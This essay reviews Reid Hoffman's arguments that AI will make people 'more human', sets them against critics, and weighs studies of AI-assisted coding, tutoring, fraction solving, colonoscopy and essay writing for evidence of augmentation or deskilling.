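In the spring of 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. That September, in *We must shape the AI tools that will in turn shape us*, Hoffman (2023) argued in the Financial Times that the answer was to accelerate. He claimed that the sooner people have the technology, the sooner they can solve their problems, including any it creates. The flying car reappears here as a failed prediction. Instead, people got the internet, which grew out of research at Arpa, a US government agency. This is another case of technology joined to an institution, though Hoffman does not draw that lesson. His main example is Filippo Brunelleschi's dome for the cathedral in Florence, with the cranes and movable scaffolding he invented to build it. The dome illustrates well how people and tools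 shape each other, but it is an odd example in an article favouring speed because it took sixteen years to build.

Hoffman made the thesis one of six maxims in a speech at the University of Perugia in May 2024. The fifth maxim in *Maxims for the AI Age* is that technology "is what makes us human". He still expects people and AI to evolve together into "a better human". He now argues that this will happen because chatbots are patient and attentive, and people who receive kindness become more capable of it, which researchers could test. In the fourth maxim, he draws on the economist Hyman Minsky, who thought that long stability makes a financial system fragile. Hoffman argues that society should take small risks with AI to prepare for large ones, which assumes that the small risks stay small.

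*Superagency*, which came out in January 2025, opens with a list of earlier panics. People feared that the printing press would spread heresy, that the telephone would replace visits, and that automation would create what Time magazine in 1961 called the "permanently unemployed". Hoffman replies that US unemployment is lower now than it was then. But a national rate doesn't show what happened to the bakers, meatcutters and car workers whose numbers, by his own account, were falling at the time. Those who feared that printing would spread heresy were also right, though many people are glad of the result. Within decades of Gutenberg, presses were spreading Martin Luther's attacks on the Church across Europe.

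Hoffman makes a stronger argument against bans in his later book than he did in *Impromptu*. He now stresses how hard it is to coordinate them. Countries and companies compete, so if one stops, others will carry on, and the temptation to do so grows with the power of the technology. He concludes that the surest way to prevent a bad future is to build a better one first. This is a serious argument against a worldwide halt, but it has less force against national rules on how companies may use AI at home, which one country can enforce on its own.

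When an interviewer for Fortune (2025) raised the idea that society should decide together about AI, Hoffman said he had never seen that happen. He argued that people have a right to build products and others have a right to adopt them, so "broadly, the market can choose", with exceptions for things like cigarettes and opioids. But Congress did decide about air pollution on everyone's behalf, and Hoffman had used the results as evidence of progress.

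By September 2026, Hoffman was giving public decisions a much larger role. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) writes that Americans are right to be wary and that too many are still waiting for the prosperity that earlier innovation promised. He calls the risk of human extinction from AI "genuine" and praises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the most powerful models and put independent evaluators inside the laboratories. He still opposes a complete moratorium, which he thinks would hand power to hostile countries. He adds that companies and governments should negotiate how ordinary people will benefit, just as they negotiate over safety. He wants local communities to decide whether to accept a data centre and on what terms.

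This is quite close to Acemoglu and Johnson's position, and it improves on the original essay because it says how the gains might reach people. Hoffman also changed his mind recently, at least on electricity. In the same post he criticises enthusiasts who insist that data centres have nothing to do with higher power bills, and says data centres have pushed costs up by 20 percent in places like New Jersey. Five months earlier, in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026), he had said that rising electricity costs had "no correlation with the data centers".

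Hoffman was still arguing against slowing down on 7 December 2026, when he spoke at a conference in San Francisco. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*, quotes his reason: "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities." That may be true, but better prediction is only one reason to slow down. Another is to give evaluators time to examine a model before its successor arrives, which the plan he had praised in September would do.

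Hoffman expects a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2027. He pointed to attacks that October on supermarket refrigerators in France, and thought the attackers had probably used freely available models stripped of their safety limits. France blames an Iranian unit, and Iran denies it. He proposes putting more computing power and effort into defence. Defenders will surely need it, but private companies own most of that computing power and will use it for defence only if it is profitable or somebody requires them to.

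## How readers responded, and what studies of AI users show

Few people seem to have responded to the Atlantic essay in writing. *Impromptu* and Hoffman's later articles attracted more comment, much of it about how fast AI should develop and what people should let it do. Studies of AI users have produced evidence relevant to Hoffman's central claim, though none of the researchers set out to test it.

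### Mignolo's answer to the essay

The only substantial response to the essay itself is a February 2023 newsletter by Mignolo, who had just attended a conference for design leaders in San Francisco. Speakers there repeatedly urged the audience to be human at work. Mignolo found it telling that people needed the reminder, and thought Hoffman's view of technology "very on brand for Silicon Valley".

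Mignolo accepts that making tools is a human activity but argues that it can still dehumanise people. The argument draws on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's instrumentalization theory, in which people turn things into tools by picking out one useful property and disregarding the rest. Someone who wants timber sees the roundness of a trunk and ignores the shade the tree gives and the animals that live in it. Software companies do the same to a community when they reduce its ties to a graph. Eventually, Mignolo writes, people do this to themselves and become "an extraction of function".

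LinkedIn would be a good example, although Mignolo doesn't mention it. The site records people's jobs, skills and contacts because employers can search for those things. Many users have found work that way, but the site also encourages them to describe themselves by what they can do for an employer.

Tools can also shield people from the effects of what they do. Feenberg gives the example of a driver who accelerates to high speed but feels only a slight pressure. He compares the driver to managers who control workers while meeting as little resistance as possible. A manager who uses a language model to reject five hundred job applicants is in much the same position.

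Hoffman does not appear to have replied to Mignolo's objection. In *Impromptu*, his warning about scammers comes closest to an answer, but the objection also covers tools that work as their makers intended.

Mignolo and Hoffman are closer on what should happen next. Mignolo doesn't want to abandon language models, but would like people to build ones that support community, art and play, and Hoffman wants something similar. But Mignolo asks "for which humans, exactly?" about OpenAI's promises of human flourishing, and thinks companies have so far put control and profit first.

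### Responses to Impromptu

The book had a warmer reception. Michael Attard, reviewing it for Gwangju News in South Korea, calls Hoffman an "unabashed believer" in AI's power to improve the world and to "spawn more enlightened humans". Attard's choice of "enlightened" shows how easily a reader takes "more human" to mean "better".

At the Computer History Museum event in October 2023, more than 70 percent of the audience members who answered a poll were excited about AI's potential. People who go to hear Hoffman speak are probably keener on AI than most. The audience's greatest concern was AI's effect on journalism and information, and Hoffman shared it. He worried that hackers, including Russian ones, would use open-source models to spread discord during the 2024 election.

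He also told them that AI would displace some workers, and gave trucking as his example. He said trucks cause 40,000 deaths a year in the United States and that autonomous driving could cut that to 1,000. The 40,000 figure is close to the total for all American road deaths, and crashes involving large trucks account for roughly an eighth of that total. Preventing even those deaths would be an excellent reason to automate trucks. But automation would replace drivers rather than amplify them, so this is a different case for AI from the one in the book's subtitle.

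The journalist Robert Wright questioned Hoffman about the pace of AI in January 2024. They spent about twelve minutes of their conversation, *Techno-Optimism vs. Techno-Pessimism* (Wright, 2024), on whether people can and should slow AI down. The Bloggingheads.tv summary (2024) lists the "pros and cons of an AI pause" among their subjects.

Hoffman had already explained at the CogX conference the previous September why he opposed a pause. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer. He also said that if people had refused to drive until cars had seat belts and crumple zones, his audience would have come "in horses and carriages".

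That is a fair point against waiting for perfect safety, but the open letter of that spring had asked for a six-month pause. The history of the car also gives some support to the other side. Americans drove for decades before the government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, and many people died in crashes they would have survived with a belt.

### The quarrel over personal data

In his early 2025 op-ed "A.I. Will Empower Humanity", Hoffman asked readers to imagine an AI that has detected that their stress falls more after a game of World of Warcraft than after a walk in nature. It might also predict, when they are about to buy a book, that they have only a 10 percent chance of getting past page 6.

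The novelist Sam Buntz found this repellent. In the Washington Examiner's *Beware the tech overlord's promise of 'enlightenment' through AI* (2025), Buntz argues that such a system knows only the "apparent self", the one that leaves data behind, and that people often behave least authentically online. Buntz also accuses Hoffman of treating people as fully known, with no point in trying anything new, and ends by advising readers to log off.

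Buntz exaggerates. Hoffman does ask whether people lose something essential when they rely less on hunches and faith, and a reader who gets the warning about page 6 can still buy the book. But Buntz is right about the example's weakness. A prediction based on someone's past reading is least reliable for a book unlike any they have read, which may be the one that changes their taste. If they always follow the advice, they will never find out that it was wrong. Mignolo's complaint is similar, since in both cases a system keeps the part of a person that it can measure.

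Hoffman gave a partial answer in a Guardian interview, which eWeek summarises. Earlier kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, acted on people, often without their permission. People have to choose to use ChatGPT, so he sees language models as a turning point for human agency.

This difference is real for someone using a chatbot at home, but it is disappearing at work. By 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify had made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had fired engineers who did not adopt the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both examples and studies what happened at a third company after management told everyone to produce more with AI.

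### Developers who doubled their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each completed. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally check before it goes into the product. He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests written by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

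The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and kept rising with experience. Their main estimate for April 2026 is a gain of 46 percent.

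The extra work was substantive. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Managers gained the most, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave an average gain from adoption of only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also consider the company, which placed no limit on spending for AI tools, closer to a best case than an average one.

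This is good evidence for augmentation if augmentation means getting more done. It is weaker evidence that the developers themselves became more capable, because by the end the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent, as automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality had not obviously collapsed. But people learn from each other by reviewing code, and the company's figures don't measure how much of that learning stopped.

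In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what new things AI had made possible for them. Forty-five percent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 percent described doing work that had been beyond their reach. The second group comes closest to what Hoffman means by amplifying human abilities, though a survey can't establish whether they could now do the new work without AI.

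Companies have little reason to find out whether AI users are learning new skills, a problem that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the "stock–formation gap". Employers and AI companies can observe on a huge scale how people use skills they already have, but they rarely see whether anyone is acquiring new ones. Experiments can measure that, but with far fewer people.

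### Students who practised with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest such experiments, with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place in autumn 2023 and covered four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms. One group of pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used a tutor version, built on the same GPT-4 model, with instructions meant to protect learning. A third group had no AI.

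During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks by 48 percent and the tutor version by 127 percent. When Bastani and colleagues then took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had one, because many had relied on it too heavily. The tutor version prevented most of this harm.

Hoffman often presents a tutor for everyone as one of AI's great promises, and these results partly support him. Changing the instructions was enough to make the same model much less damaging. But a tutor should do more than avoid harm, and pupils whose marks more than doubled in practice showed little benefit when they worked alone.

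*The Age of De-Skilling* (Appiah, 2025), which The Atlantic published nearly three years after Hoffman's essay, describes a more encouraging trial. Students in a large Harvard physics course took one lesson from a skilled instructor and another from an AI tutor that gave hints and broke problems into steps. They learned more from the AI tutor, and in less time. Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, adds that these students knew they would have to sit exams in class, which gave them a reason to use the tutor well.

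Adults without that incentive mostly take the AI's answer. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people recruited online a series of fraction problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do without AI.

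In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of those problems and the others solved 74 percent. That gap is probably too wide, because Liu and colleagues had excluded participants who did badly in the practice round, and weak ones in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. They corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people, using a test taken before the AI appeared. This time the AI group solved 71 percent and the others 77 percent. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second the difference was small enough to be chance.

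Six points is a noticeable loss after fifteen minutes of help. Nobody tested the participants again the next day, so the loss may not last, and some may have done worse because they were annoyed to lose the sidebar. They were also paid the same whether or not they answered correctly.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered a good deal. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose their own approach, so the more determined ones may have preferred hints. Still, the pattern fits Hoffman's advice to treat the model as a copilot, though most participants did not use it that way.

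### Doctors who looked for polyps with AI

Deskilling, in the strict sense, happens when people lose a skill they already had because a tool does the work, so the term doesn't cover pupils who copy answers and fail to learn something. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

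*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The comparison covers 1,443 procedures, but the study was not randomized, and the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods.

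A later study in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least five millimetres, a slightly different measure from the earlier study's. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 percent of patients at the start and 27.2 percent at the end, and AI made no clear difference to their results while they were using it.

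The seven less experienced doctors raised their detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep the gain after the AI was taken away, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate was roughly back where it had started. The AI had helped them find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so a small lasting change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

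The Norwegian result makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't show that the Polish result was due to chance. Patients may benefit overall whether or not doctors lose skill. Appiah cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection by about 20 percent, and concludes that doctors would be irresponsible to refuse it out of pride. That is right when the AI is switched on, but the Polish centres continued to do some colonoscopies without it. If the doctors' skill had declined, those patients had less skilled doctors and no help from the AI.

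### Which skills make people human

Nobody would call a doctor less human for missing a polyp. Appiah's essay distinguishes skills people can safely lose from those they need to keep. Sailors stopped navigating by the stars when they got satellite navigation, and few of them need that skill today. The US Naval Academy has brought back basic training in it in case someone jams the satellites, but a handful of competent navigators may be enough for a fleet.

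Other losses are harder to judge. Hoffman says that vinyl records made love songs more accessible, while Appiah describes what recorded music displaced. In middle-class homes of the nineteenth century, people who loved music usually had to play it, and a family might hear a Brahms symphony as a piano duet in the parlour. Once the gramophone let them hear the whole orchestra at home, they heard far more music but played less of it themselves.

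Appiah worries most about "constitutive de-skilling", the loss of capacities such as judgment, imagination and empathy. People might get used to choosing from a menu of plausible replies and stop searching for the right word. Their conversation would become shallower and they would have less patience with ambiguity, without any dramatic failure to alert them. Appiah agrees with Hoffman that human beings have always stored their knowledge in tools and built on what earlier generations left. But constitutive de-skilling is a way AI could make people less human, and Hoffman's forecast for 2060 doesn't describe one.

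In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring such capacities than the studies of fractions and pull requests did. They divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. After three sessions, 18 of them returned for a fourth, in which those who had used the model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

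In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that the study became famous and that scientists soon warned against reading too much into it.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study designed like Kosmyna and colleagues' needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how they had corrected for chance findings. Weaker brain connectivity need not mean less thought. The search-engine group could quote their essays just as well as the group without tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help dulls the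 mind.

The finding about ownership is easier to believe, but it may mean only that people correctly judged how much of the essay they had written. Unsurprisingly, they also couldn't quote sentences a machine had composed. Asking them to explain their argument would be a better test of whether they had thought about the subject. Stanković and colleagues point out that the researchers did ask about this but did not report the answers.
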